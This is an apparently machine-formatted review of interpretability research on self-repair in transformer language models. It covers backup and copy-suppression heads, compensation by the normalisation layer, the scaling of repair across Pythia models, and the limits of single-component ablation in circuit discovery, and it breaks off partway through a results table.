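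Some of the erasure may have little to do with what the model is predicting. Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, traced it to the shape of a common activation function, SiLU, defined as t/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). In a gated MLP, the type used in Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, each neuron reads a value from the residual stream along one direction, multiplies it by a gate, and writes the product along a fixed output direction. SiLU equals 0.73 at t = 1 and −0.27 at t = −1, so a "closed" gate still lets through a small negative multiple of the value. If the neuron writes roughly along the direction it reads, it strengthens that direction when the gate is open and subtracts a little of it when the gate is closed. Between 62% and 83% of gates are closed at a typical token.

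Together, the neurons in the next MLP cancel 15% to 46% of a direction on average. The effect varies widely between directions, and the MLP amplifies a fifth to a third of them. If an experimenter removes what a layer wrote, the next MLP stops cancelling part of it, which looks like compensation.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested whether the opposition specifically targets the previous layer's output, and it doesn't seem to. The next MLP opposed that layer's output from a different token at least as strongly as its output from the same token. They then continued training a small Qwen model while gradually removing the negative part of the gate function. The average cosine similarity between adjacent layers' contributions went from −0.18 to +0.02, while an otherwise identical run that kept the negative part ended at −0.17. The altered model also predicted text somewhat worse.

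Patrawala and colleagues interpreted the opposition between adjacent layers as selective, with one layer adding candidate features and the next removing the inappropriate ones. The newer result makes that interpretation much harder to support. Patrawala and colleagues also saw no opposition between layers in GPT-2, but Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that the presence of the previous layer's output does make GPT-2's MLPs write less along that output's direction. The layers add even more along the same direction for other reasons, so the net comparison hides the effect. In GPT-2, which has no gates, the opposition comes from active neurons that write against the direction they read. These results are averages over directions, and nobody has measured how much this opposition contributes to the repair of a particular token's logit.

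### Heads that contribute more

McDougall and colleagues worked out from the weights of GPT-2 Small that suppression heads attend more to a name when the name movers copy it, and lower that name's logit. Backup heads are wired the opposite way, so they attend less to a copied name and raise its logit. Ablating the name movers reverses both changes in attention, and both reversals raise the logit of "Mary".

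It is less clear what signal the backup heads use. Most of them seem to depend little on the obvious candidate, the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of "Mary". When McDougall and colleagues removed this direction from the change caused by the ablation and passed the rest on to the later heads, most backup heads responded almost as before. The name movers must write something else that holds the backup heads back, but McDougall and colleagues did not identify it.

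In a related result, Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backup heads began moving names as well. Perhaps both kinds of head act on a shared signal that a name still needs moving, and the name movers usually remove that signal first. The intervention is crude, though, because it amounts to zero-ablating everything between the two sets of heads.

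A similar substitution can happen inside a single head. An attention head turns its scores for earlier positions into weights that add up to one, so lowering one weight raises the others. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that this hides the importance of a score when several heavily weighted positions hold similar information. Suppose three positions have scores of 5, 5 and 0, and the first two hold the same vector v, so the head's output contains 0.997v. If we remove the first position, almost all of its weight goes to the second and the output still contains 0.993v, so ablating the two positions one at a time would suggest that neither matters.

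### Rescaling by the final normalisation

Repair can also occur when no other component changes. S is proportional to the length of the residual stream vector (after centring, in some models). A head that matters for a prediction often writes in the same general direction as the rest of the stream, so removing its output shortens the vector. This lowers S, which increases every remaining contribution.

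Suppose the ablated head is in the last layer and nothing but the normalisation comes after it. Let S be the factor before the ablation and S′ the factor after it. The remaining stream plus the replacement output would give logit + ΔDE under the old factor, and the model now divides by S′ instead of S. The new logit is therefore (S/S′)(logit + ΔDE). Subtracting the old logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

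Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

The first term is the repair. It multiplies the whole logit, not just the head's share, so a tiny change in S can matter. Suppose the correct token's logit is 12 (counting from the average logit), the head contributed 0.5, its replacement contributes nothing, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 12 = 0.24 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.27 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in S makes up for nearly half of the head's contribution.

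Rushing and Nanda checked that S does fall. They ablated one last-layer head in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and looked at the 2% of tokens where that head contributed most. S fell in 91% of these cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another last-layer head sometimes raised a token's logit even though the head had been increasing that logit. Only the normalisation could have caused this, because the model has no attention or MLP layer after these heads.

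### Adding the channels up

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, put these channels into one account. They used IOI sentences and measured the gap between the logits of the right and the wrong name. They zero-ablated "retrieval heads", which attend to the right name and copy it much as the name movers do. Then they defined five quantities:

- D, the deficit, is the direct contribution that the ablated heads lose.
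- R, the release, is the change in the copy-suppression heads' contribution, and is positive when they subtract less.
- B, the backup response, is the change in the contribution of every other head and MLP.
- N is whatever change remains, which comes from the final normalisation.
- H, the harm, is the amount by which the gap between the two names shrinks.

The gap changes by −D + R + B + N, and H is that change with its sign reversed, so

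H = D − R − B − N

The total repair is D − H, which equals R + B + N. This equation holds whatever the model does, because N is defined as the remainder, so we learn about the model only from the sizes of the terms.

In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, the suppression heads normally reduce the gap by 0.41 logits, or about 9%. When Gupta and colleagues ablated the ten most important retrieval heads, the rest of the model made up 0.97 logits. Other heads and MLPs supplied 0.51 of this and released suppression supplied 0.32, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. That 0.32 was already most of the 0.41 that released suppression could supply. With twenty or more heads ablated, other heads and MLPs supplied at least twice as much as released suppression.

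Excluding normalisation, released suppression accounts for about 39% of the repair here. McDougall and colleagues reported the same percentage for GPT-2 Small, but they removed only three heads, so the match is probably a coincidence.

When an erasure neuron subtracts less, the change counts towards B rather than R, because R covers only attention heads. The 0.51 logits therefore don't come entirely from other heads compensating.

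In the Pythia models, Gupta and colleagues also ran a path cut, a version of path patching that removes the retrieval heads' output only from the input to selected later heads. The suppression heads subtracted less, as expected if they read the retrieval heads directly. The backup heads hardly changed or contributed slightly less, although the same heads had contributed more after a full ablation. Backup heads in these models therefore seem to respond to some wider change in the computation. This is hard to reconcile with the result in GPT-2 Small, where changing the direct input from the name movers was enough to change the backup heads' behavior. The two experiments used different models and procedures, and either difference could explain the discrepancy.

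### Larger models restore less

The Pythia models are useful for comparing model sizes because they were all trained on the same text in the same order. Ablating ten heads does more damage in some of them than in others, so Gupta and colleagues compared six models at the same deficit, D = 0.5 logits. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, restored about 0.55 logits and ended up slightly better at the task than before the ablation. The largest, with 12 billion, restored only about 0.12 logits, leaving a net loss of about 0.38.

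They then chose ablations that removed roughly 0.8 logits and measured each channel on 2,000 new sentences. The last column is the repair divided by the deficit, and the other figures are in logits.

| Pythia model | Deficit | Released suppression | Other heads | MLPs | Normalisation | Harm | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 108% |
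| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 32% |

Compensation seems to drop abruptly between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. The three smaller models restored everything, and the three larger ones restored less than half. The contribution of each channel also changes unevenly with size. Released suppression accounted for most of the compensation at 410 million parameters and none at 1 billion, where other heads overcompensated. In the 1-billion model, a single head accounted for 90% of the positive response among heads, so that row depends heavily on one component.

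Gupta and colleagues attribute part of the decline to larger models having less suppression to release. The suppression heads remove about 1.1 logits in the smallest model, a quarter of the gap, and 0.2 in the largest. In the four smaller models, the right name's lead also rises above its final value in the middle layers and then falls, while in the two largest it keeps growing until the end. This overshoot disappears when the right name is compared with the rest of the vocabulary instead of with the wrong name, which weakens the idea that suppression in small models corrects an overshoot. Released suppression also doesn't explain the repair in the 1-billion and 1.4-billion models, which was full with no release.

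The larger models still have backup heads. When Gupta and colleagues held the responding heads of the 12-billion-parameter model at their original outputs, the harm grew by 0.30 logits, even though the net change across all the other heads had been only 0.07. Thirty-four heads produced most of the positive response in that model. Smaller contributions from other heads may be offsetting this response, but Gupta and colleagues have not tested this.

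Checks on other model families support parts of the result. In four OPT models from Meta, the deficit left after released suppression grew with size and slightly exceeded the original deficit at 6.7 billion parameters, but this check covers only one channel. A second check rounded the retrieval heads' weights to 4 bits instead of ablating the heads. The share of the deficit that reached the output rose from 0.41 in the smallest OPT model to 0.98 in the largest, and from 0.55 to 0.91 across the Pythia models, though not steadily. In Llama 3.1 8B the same channels account for the repair, but one model can't show a trend with size.

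These results come from one retrieval task built from sentence templates. Each Pythia size is a single trained model, and the error bars cover variation between prompts, not between training runs. With only six models and a break in the middle of the trend, I trust the claim that repair can be much weaker in a larger model more than any particular curve relating repair to model size.

### Why a 7-billion-parameter model restored 70% elsewhere

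McGrath and colleagues found that later layers restored about 70% of the loss in a 7-billion-parameter model, but the Pythia model of almost the same size restored 32%. The two designs differ in several ways that could produce the gap.

McGrath and colleagues removed whole attention layers on factual prompts. Gupta and colleagues removed selected heads from several layers on IOI sentences and deliberately left the suppression heads in place.

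The choice of metric may matter as much. McGrath and colleagues measured a single logit, so any later MLP that lowers the top token's logit less after an ablation counts as compensation. If the metric is the gap between two names' logits, a change that affects both equally cancels out. The 70% also comes from the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, while the 32% is a ratio of averages for one set of heads.

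Normalisation does not help explain the gap. McGrath and colleagues held S fixed, so their 70% excludes repair through normalisation, which the 32% includes. The two results are compatible, and neither is a general rate of repair for models of about 7 billion parameters.

### How much of the repair is rescaling?

Estimates for normalisation look even further apart, but they are percentages of different quantities. Rushing and Nanda estimated that it repairs around 30% of a head's direct effect. Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% of what they call recruitment, the change in a later component's contribution after they disturb an earlier one.

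In Rushing and Nanda's formula, the change in S multiplies the entire logit. Ahmad and colleagues looked at one later neuron at a time, and rescaling can only multiply that neuron's own contribution. If S/S′ is again 1.02, rescaling adds 0.24 to a logit of 12. One of their neurons in a Gemma model contributed −1.42, and the same rescaling would change that by only −0.03. The neuron's contribution actually rose by 1.89.

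The interventions also differ. Ahmad and colleagues shifted a neuron's activation, rather than deleting it, towards its value on a statement with the opposite truth value. This can leave the residual stream's length unchanged or increase it. They say their result does not carry over to deletion, which tends to shrink the stream. Their 4.5% also comes from pushing the neuron far beyond its natural values. The figure was at most 0.6% for the ordinary swap between a true statement and its false counterpart.

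The 30% figure is imprecise because it is based on selected tokens and capped percentages. Rushing and Nanda warn that it could partly reflect normalisation repairing more than the head's whole effect in 30% of cases.

The figures from Gupta and colleagues mostly fall in between, at about 14% of the repair in GPT-2 XL with ten heads ablated and 1% to 15% of the deficit in the Pythia models. They used zero ablation, which tends to disturb S the most, but they measured a gap of about 4 logits between two names, which rescaling changes less than it would a full logit of 12.

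Researchers can prevent rescaling during an ablation by freezing the normalisation scale S at its original value. When Gong and colleagues did this in GPT-2 Small, the backup heads stood out more clearly, so rescaling cannot explain why those heads appeared to compensate.

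## Whether the model repairs itself or the ablation releases a standing opposition

After an ablation, later heads and neurons often add more to the right answer or subtract less from it. This could mean that the model contains spare components that do little until another component fails. It could also mean that later components already oppose earlier ones in the intact model, and the ablation removes what they were opposing. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this standing opposition is the only explanation for self-repair. Their evidence is the most careful on this question, but it is more compatible with spare components than their conclusion suggests.

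### Why one deletion cannot settle it

The toy model of McGrath and colleagues shows the difficulty. In it, y = x + f, and x normally equals the input u. They discuss two kinds of f, an erasing term and a switch. A third kind, which they do not discuss, is a top-up term, f = u − x, which makes up any shortfall in x.

| Later term | f, x intact | f, x halved | f, x deleted | y, x intact | y, x deleted |
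|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing | −u | −u/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch | 0 | u | u | u | u |
| Top-up | 0 | u/2 | u | u | u |

Deleting x raises f by u in every row and leaves y unchanged, so the change in f is consistent with the erasing term, the switch and the top-up term. We can identify the erasing term from f before the deletion, because only that term starts below zero. But the switch and the top-up term give the same f when x is intact and when it is deleted, so we have to weaken x partially to tell them apart.

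Real components can also mix these behaviours. If a head contributes 0.1 logits in the intact model and 0.4 after an ablation, it may have switched on in response. Alternatively, other information may already have been enough for the head to contribute 0.4, with the ablated component reducing that by 0.3.

### Turning a signal down by degrees

Ahmad and colleagues therefore weakened a signal in steps. They had four instruction-tuned models (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 9 billion parameters) judge the paired true and false statements. They measured the average logit of the right answer words minus that of the wrong ones.

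In each model, replacing the activations of one or two neurons with their activations on the twin statement removed 53% to 57% of the model's total margin. Ahmad and colleagues call these neurons the core. They set the core's signal with a dose λ, where +1 is the intact value, 0 carries no truth signal and −1 is the twin's value.

Their measurement nests one intervention inside another. They first hold the core at a chosen dose, and hold it at the mirror-image value on the twin. At λ = ½, for example, the core sits halfway to the midpoint on both statements, from opposite sides. Inside this altered model they pick a later direction r, which can be a single neuron or a one-dimensional part of a head or MLP. They replace r's activation with the one it has on the twin under the same alteration, and define r's contribution as

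E(λ) = margin with r left alone − margin with r replaced

If E is positive, r supports the right verdict at that dose, and if E is negative, r opposes it. Both margins come from the same altered model, so the core's own effect on the margin cancels out. E is a total effect, so it also captures directions that act through later components.

Ahmad and colleagues found that, between λ = −1 and λ = +1, most contributions are close to a straight line:

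E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what r contributes when the core carries no truth signal, so it must come from information that reached r by other routes. The slope γ is how much of the core's signal reaches the verdict through r. Directions with a negative slope are counterweights, which work against the core's signal, and those with a positive slope are relays, which pass it on.

For one neuron in the last layer of the Qwen model, the own term is about −1.79 and the slope is about −1.16. The neuron lowers the margin by 1.79 + 1.16 = 2.95 logits in the intact model, but by only 1.79 when the core's signal is gone. An ablation study would record the difference as 1.16 logits of compensation, even though the neuron still opposes the right verdict. It starts to support that verdict only when the core pushes the model slightly harder towards the wrong answer than the twin's value would.

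An ordinary ablation could not have pushed it that far through the core, because zero and mean ablation give the core the same value on a statement and its twin. They can remove the difference between the two but not reverse it.

### How well the line fits

The core could reach 81 of the directions that Ahmad and colleagues examined, and 68 of these had slopes reliably different from zero. Of the 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13 reachable directions, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly failed the significance test.

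Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses +1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at +½ and −½ without refitting. The lines explained 65% of the variance at the new doses in the Mistral model, 80% in Gemma, and about 90% in Qwen and Llama. This is good evidence against a sharp switch at one fixed dose, which would have put the contributions at the half doses far from the line.

The half-dose result is weaker evidence that the response is linear, because the half doses lie between doses used in the fit, and any smooth curve should predict them reasonably well. Joining the measured points on either side of each half dose gave about a quarter of the fitted line's squared error. The response does bend slightly, but allowing for the bend barely changes the slopes.

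The test also averages over roughly 500 to 600 pairs of statements per model. If a neuron switched on abruptly, but at a different dose for each pair, its average response would still be smooth. So the averages can't rule out abrupt switching within individual pairs.

The model's weights give some independent support. For each later direction, Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the core's output aligns with what that direction reads from the residual stream. Directions with closer alignment tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 across the four models. Alignment does not predict whether the slope is positive or negative. It also predicts how much a direction matters in the intact model about as well as it predicts steepness, so it is not clearly specific to steepness.

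The main limits are the choice of directions and the range of doses. Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose output raises or lowers words related to truth and falsity, such as "true" or "lie", so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays applies to this selection. They also studied only one kind of verdict, read at one token.

Beyond λ = −1 the response levels off, and only ten of the 68 directions stay on their lines. Ordinary ablations often fall outside the tested range, so the law is least secure for some of the ablations it is supposed to explain. Mean ablation can produce large doses when a statement and its twin have similar activations, and its doses reached 5.1 in either direction.

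### A counterweight can still be a spare part

A direction with a negative slope opposes the core's signal, but not necessarily the right answer. According to the coefficients that Ahmad and colleagues report, about a third of the 52 counterweights have a positive own term, so they support the right verdict when the core's signal is gone.

One neuron in the Mistral model has an own term of +0.095 and a slope of −0.093. It contributes 0.002 logits in the intact model and 0.095 at dose zero. Its average response is close to a straight line, though someone who compared only these two values would call it a dormant backup that had switched on. It behaves like the top-up term in the toy model. Most of the positive own terms are small, and the strongest counterweights in all four models have negative own terms, so erasure dominates in this sample. But the law alone does not distinguish a component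 that merely stops subtracting from one that makes up a shortfall.

Ahmad and colleagues also concede they cannot rule out a component that has almost no coupling to the core in the intact model and becomes active only under ablation. Such a component would be hard to find. Gong and colleagues proved that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in the intact model.

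### The test on GPT-2's name movers

GPT-2 Small's circuit for the Mary-and-John task is a useful test because other researchers had already identified its heads. Ahmad and colleagues took name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and paired each sentence with a twin in which the two names are exchanged. Ten of the heads they examined are in later layers, where the core can affect them. They count 11.6 as a backup head, although it was not among the original eight.

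| Head | Role | Slope γ | Follows the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Yes |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | Yes |
| 11.6 | Backup | −0.058 | Yes |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | No |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 | No |
| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 | No |

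All seven heads that follow the law are counterweights. Head 10.7 has by far the steepest slope, as expected from its copy suppression. Two of the three heads that do not follow the law, 10.1 and 10.6, have slopes too small to distinguish from zero.

Head 11.10 is an exception because its contribution reverses direction partway as the core's signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues traced this to head 10.7, which responds to the name movers and in turn affects 11.10. When they moved 10.7 together with the two name movers, the response of 11.10 became nearly straight and its slope steepened to −0.27. This plausibly explains the exception, but finding the explanation took a second intervention. In a larger network, many components could respond to the core indirectly, through other components.

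No head in layer 8 or earlier had a reliable slope, as expected, since the core cannot affect earlier layers. This check is somewhat fragile. If the fit leaves out the intact dose, one earlier head has a significant slope and two later heads no longer do.

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the reported backup behaviour is the release of a coupling already active in the intact model. This conclusion fits the slopes well, but it has more difficulty explaining two things about the backup heads.

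The slopes are small. The table includes six of the original eight backup heads, and their slopes add up to about 0.26 logits. When Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers, the direct contribution of all eight rose by 1.11 logits. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Gong and colleagues removed the whole output of three name movers, while Ahmad and colleagues varied only the name signal in two. Still, nobody has shown that the straight-line law accounts for the amount of backup after an ordinary ablation. Mean ablation would also put head 9.6 outside the tested range on 40% of the sentence pairs.

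Pure erasure also can't explain the backup heads. Their combined contribution already favored the right name in the intact model, and the ablation nearly tripled it. A component that only stops subtracting can raise its contribution to zero but no higher. The name movers must therefore have been suppressing further support for "Mary" from these heads.

Backup heads and suppression heads both contributed to the repair that Gupta and colleagues measured in GPT-2 XL, but their experiments on Pythia models show that the balance can change. They ablated retrieval heads, then fixed the responding heads at their outputs from the intact model to see how much more the model lost. In the 410-million-parameter model, fixing the backup heads raised the net loss from −0.07 to 0.08 logits, and also fixing the suppression heads raised it to 0.73, so most of the protection came through suppression. In the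 2.8-billion-parameter model, fixing the backup heads alone raised the loss from 0.48 to 1.32. A single ratio between the two kinds of response is therefore unlikely to hold across models.

### Opposition between neighbouring layers

Opposition is easier to establish without ablation. Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other in ordinary runs. In the five model families with this pattern (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2 but was as low as −0.4 for some pairs. Layers further apart mostly wrote in unrelated or similar directions.

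Across tokens and layers, the similarities form two clusters, a large one near −0.2 and a smaller one near +0.1, so the average does not come from a few extreme cases. The opposition is strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, and the MLPs seem to produce most of it.

Training produces this pattern. Patrawala and colleagues examined checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and found no consistent opposition 5% of the way through training. By 21% it had appeared between layers in the middle of the network, and it then grew stronger and spread. All of this happened during pretraining, so instruction tuning cannot be the cause. Ahmad and colleagues similarly found that their counterweights responded in the base versions of all four models, before instruction tuning.

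When Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's contribution, the next layer responded nearly in proportion, which resembled the straight lines that Ahmad and colleagues reported. But when Patrawala and colleagues removed the contribution entirely, the next layer often began to write in the same direction as the missing contribution, especially early in the network. A layer that had only been erasing the contribution would have just stopped opposing it. Writing in the missing direction looks more like replacing some of what was removed, although they warn that removing a whole contribution puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

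They suggest that GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi, the two families without the pattern, may lack it because both apply dropout after the attention and MLP blocks. This is a guess, since only two of the seven families are exceptions, and Dam and Gopalakrishnan's results point to the activation function instead.

GPT-2 has the best-known backup heads but shows no net reversal between neighbouring layers, so a model can compensate without one. The opposition in other model families may therefore have little to do with backup heads. That opposition also covers everything a layer writes, much of which may not affect the logit that a self-repair experiment measures.

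### Why would a model compensate at all?

McGrath and colleagues point out that compensation looks like a waste of parameters, because a model never loses an attention layer in normal use.

McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot explain it there. They conjecture that training has a "natural dropout", in which gradient descent occasionally breaks a component and networks that can work around the damage do better. This would favour true backup components. The conjecture fits the Pythia head that abruptly stopped moving names during training while performance held steady, but that single case could have other causes. The researchers also mention that others have suggested superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, but they do not work out how it would produce compensation.

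Small models can be robust to damage without training on corrupted inputs. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained attention-only transformers on clean arithmetic sequences and then deleted or replaced some of the numbers in the input. The models still often gave the right continuation. Ablating all eight heads in a single layer also left accuracy close to normal, averaged over the choice of layer. These experiments do not test the natural dropout hypothesis, which concerns damage inside the network during training.

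Rushing and Nanda propose iterative inference, the hypothesis that each layer reduces the error in the residual stream's rough estimate of the final output. Many heads could do the same job, and the first one to act would also write a signal that the job is done. If an experimenter ablates that head, the signal is missing, so a later head would do the job.

Error correction of this kind could produce both released opposition and new support. Suppose the right final value for a logit is 4, and a later layer closes half of whatever gap remains. If the earlier layers bring the logit to 5, the later layer subtracts 0.5. If an ablation removes 2 logits, the value falls to 3 and the same layer adds 0.5. The measured self-repair is 1 logit, half because the layer stopped subtracting and half because it started adding. The layer's response is a straight line with a negative slope, so Ahmad and colleagues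 would classify it as a counterweight, but it also works as a partial spare.

Rushing and Nanda have some evidence for the iterative inference hypothesis. They fed the output of certain heads back into the same heads' input and found that some then contributed less, in proportion to how much of it they added, as one would expect if a head's output signals that its task is already done. But other heads contributed more, and some did a mixture of both. The hypothesis also fits poorly with tasks that need several specialised heads in a fixed order, such as the S-inhibition heads acting on the name movers, because a model can't easily repeat a whole chain like that at every layer.

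The training history of the Pythia models gives the error-correction idea some support. Gupta and colleagues compared checkpoints of four models and found that suppression broadly rose and fell with how far the middle layers overshot the final answer. But this is only a correlation, and the overshoot depends on which tokens one compares.

Compensation could also be a side effect of the unnatural internal states that ablation creates. Rushing and Nanda suspect that many apparent repairs are uninteresting side effects of this kind. Rescaling by the final normalisation is a clear example, though it accounts for only part of the repair.

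The counterweights are harder to dismiss in this way. Ahmad and colleagues found them at doses between a statement's normal activation and its twin's, and Patrawala and colleagues found opposition without intervening. The dose experiments show that compensation doesn't require the extreme values that zero ablation often produces, although an activation from the twin can still be unnatural in combination with the rest of the original run.

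Of these explanations, iterative inference fits the widest range of results, because it allows the same component to subtract in one situation and add in another. None of the experiments shows that training produced compensation for this reason. Dam and Gopalakrishnan's work suggests that some of the opposition may serve no purpose and just result from the activation function.

### What each reading counts against

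If a model has spare components, its circuits are not unique. A researcher could identify the heads that normally write the answer, remove them, and find that a different set writes it instead. This holds whether the spare heads switch on suddenly or gradually, as long as they can supply the answer.

Standing opposition is evidence against the components being independent. Even without an ablation, what head 10.7 subtracts depends on what the name movers have written, so neither has a fixed effect that can be measured separately and added to the other's. But a component that only erases gives the model no second way to reach the answer. If it were the only component that responded to an ablation, the original circuit could still be unique.

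Top-up components count against both claims, and GPT-2's backup heads seem to be top-up components. Several of them respond to the name movers within the normal range of activations, and together they can write "Mary" when the name movers are ablated. The last step of that circuit is therefore neither independent nor unique, even if every backup head responds linearly.

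## Why removing one component at a time misleads

Most circuit searches test a component by changing it alone and measuring the effect on the output. This misleads for GPT-2 Small's name mover heads because other heads compensate when a name mover is removed. Even without backup heads, single ablations can make an important component look useless or count one contribution twice.

### Two components and three gates

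*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes circuits using logic gates. Suppose components A₁ and A₂ both feed a third component. The third is an OR gate if it needs only one of these inputs, an AND gate if it needs both, and an additive gate if it adds its inputs together.

They illustrate this with a toy transformer that has two heads. For the first two gates, each head outputs 1, so the total input x is 2. The OR gate computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x) and the AND gate computes ReLU(x − 1), where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. For the additive gate, the heads output 1 and 1.5. Zero-ablating the heads gives these losses:

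| Gate | Intact output | Loss without A₁ | Loss without A₂ | Sum of single losses | Loss without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Additive | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

When both inputs to a gate are on, removing them together lowers the output by more than the sum of their separate effects for OR, by less than the sum for AND, and by exactly the sum for addition. Someone who removed only one input at a time would conclude that neither input matters to the OR gate, and would credit the AND gate's inputs together with twice what the gate produces.

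The pattern reverses if we start with both heads missing and restore them. With the OR gate, restoring either head gains 1 and restoring both still gains only 1, which is less than the sum of the separate gains. With the AND gate, restoring either head alone gains nothing and restoring both gains 1, which is more than the sum.

### What noising and denoising searches miss

Circuit searches can use either noising or denoising. A noising search, such as ACDC, runs the model on the original prompt and swaps in activations from a corrupted prompt. A denoising search runs the model on the corrupted prompt and restores the original activations.

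A noising search finds all the inputs to AND gates and additive gates, but misses some or all of the inputs to OR gates. ACDC keeps only one input to an OR gate, just as it would keep only one of two identical chains. Methods that learn a mask over the edges also tend to keep only one, because a second adds nothing to faithfulness and makes the circuit bigger. Edge attribution patching estimates each edge's effect with all the others in place, so it finds neither. Denoising recovers all the inputs to OR gates but misses some or all of the inputs to AND gates.

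Chen and colleagues therefore run both searches. They label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising does, and additive if both do. They tried this on the IOI task in GPT-2 Small and checked the labels by deleting one or two edges into the same component. Deleting one OR edge barely changed the output. Deleting two AND edges did about as much damage as deleting one, and deleting two additive edges did much more.

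The OR and AND labels also fit what the heads do. Edges into an OR gate nearly always came from heads of the same class, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, while edges into an AND gate came from heads of different classes. For instance, an induction head needed both a duplicate token head and a previous token head.

The labels depend on how many edges each search keeps. If the noising search keeps far more than the denoising search, additive edges near the cut-off are mislabelled as AND edges. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the two searches should return equal numbers of edges, which worked acceptably in their tests but has no other justification.

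With ACDC, the combined search found circuits about as faithful as those found by noising alone. But deleting a circuit found by the combined search hurt the model's performance more than deleting a noising circuit of the same size. A good faithfulness score is therefore no evidence that a search has found every input to an OR gate.

Denoising still won't reliably find backup heads. In the toy gates, both inputs are fully active in the intact model, but backup head 10.6 in GPT-2 Small contributes only 0.07 logits to the gap between the names, rising to 0.21 when the name movers are removed. A denoising experiment copies the head's output from the intact run, so it restores the contribution of 0.07 rather than 0.21.

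### A backup that leaves no trace

Gong and colleagues show how bad this can get with a small construction. Let q be 1 when the main component is present and 0 when it is missing. Let a be the activation of a backup, normally 1, and 0 if someone ablates it. The logits are

z = z_base + [q + (1 − q)a] · w

where w is the change in the logits that the main component normally supplies. Add an irrelevant component whose activation is also 1 and which does not appear in the formula at all.

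When q is 1, the bracket equals 1 for any value of a, so ablating the backup changes nothing. Ablating the irrelevant component also changes nothing. The gradient with respect to a is (1 − q)w, which is zero, and so is the irrelevant component's gradient. The two components also have the same activation, so any score calculated from activation, gradient and ablation effect will be the same for both. But if q drops to 0, the bracket becomes a, and the backup supplies all of w.

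The natural remedy is to measure each candidate twice, and this is what their method, conditional co-ablation, does. For a candidate u and a set S of components already known to matter:

- effect of u with S present = z(intact) − z(without u)
- effect of u with S removed = z(without S) − z(without S and u)
- score = size of the second effect − size of the first

Each effect is a list of logit changes, one per token in the vocabulary. Its size is the variance of those changes, weighted by the intact model's token probabilities and averaged over prompts. Raising every logit by the same amount has zero variance, as it should, because it leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

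A positive score means that removing u does more damage after S has been removed. For the toy gates, we measure the size of an effect by squared loss and let S be the other input. An input to the OR gate then scores 1, and an input to the AND gate scores −1. An input to the additive gate scores 0, however important it is, because removing it has the same effect whether or not S is present.

The method also has a neat connection to the table of gates. Define the interaction between two components as their joint effect minus the sum of their single effects:

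I(u, s) = effect(u, s) − effect(u) − effect(s)

This is 1 for the OR gate, −1 for the AND gate and 0 for addition. For larger sets, the interaction is whatever remains of the joint effect after subtracting the single effects and all the interactions within smaller subsets. Gong and colleagues prove that

effect of u with S removed = effect(u) + Σ I(u, s) + Σ I(u, s, s′) + …

where the sums run over single members of S, then pairs, and so on. The proof is short. The effect of u after removing S is the joint effect of S and u together, minus the effect of S. Write both as sums of interactions, and every term without u appears in both and cancels.

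With three name movers, the expansion has seven interaction terms: three pairs, three triples and one involving all four heads. Measuring each one would require ablating every subset, but conditional co-ablation gets their total from a single comparison. However, positive and negative interactions can cancel within that total. In the IOI task, most of the information seems to be in the pairs, since a version that ignored the larger interactions found the backup heads nearly as well.

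### How well conditional co-ablation finds the backups

Removing GPT-2 Small's three name movers and eight known backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, which is the OR pattern.

Gong and colleagues then ranked the model's other 141 heads in several ways and checked how high the eight backups placed. They scored each ranking by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup, so guessing scores 0.5.

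| Basis of the ranking | State of the model | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating each head alone | Intact | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based attribution score | Intact | 0.665 |
| Ablating each head | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
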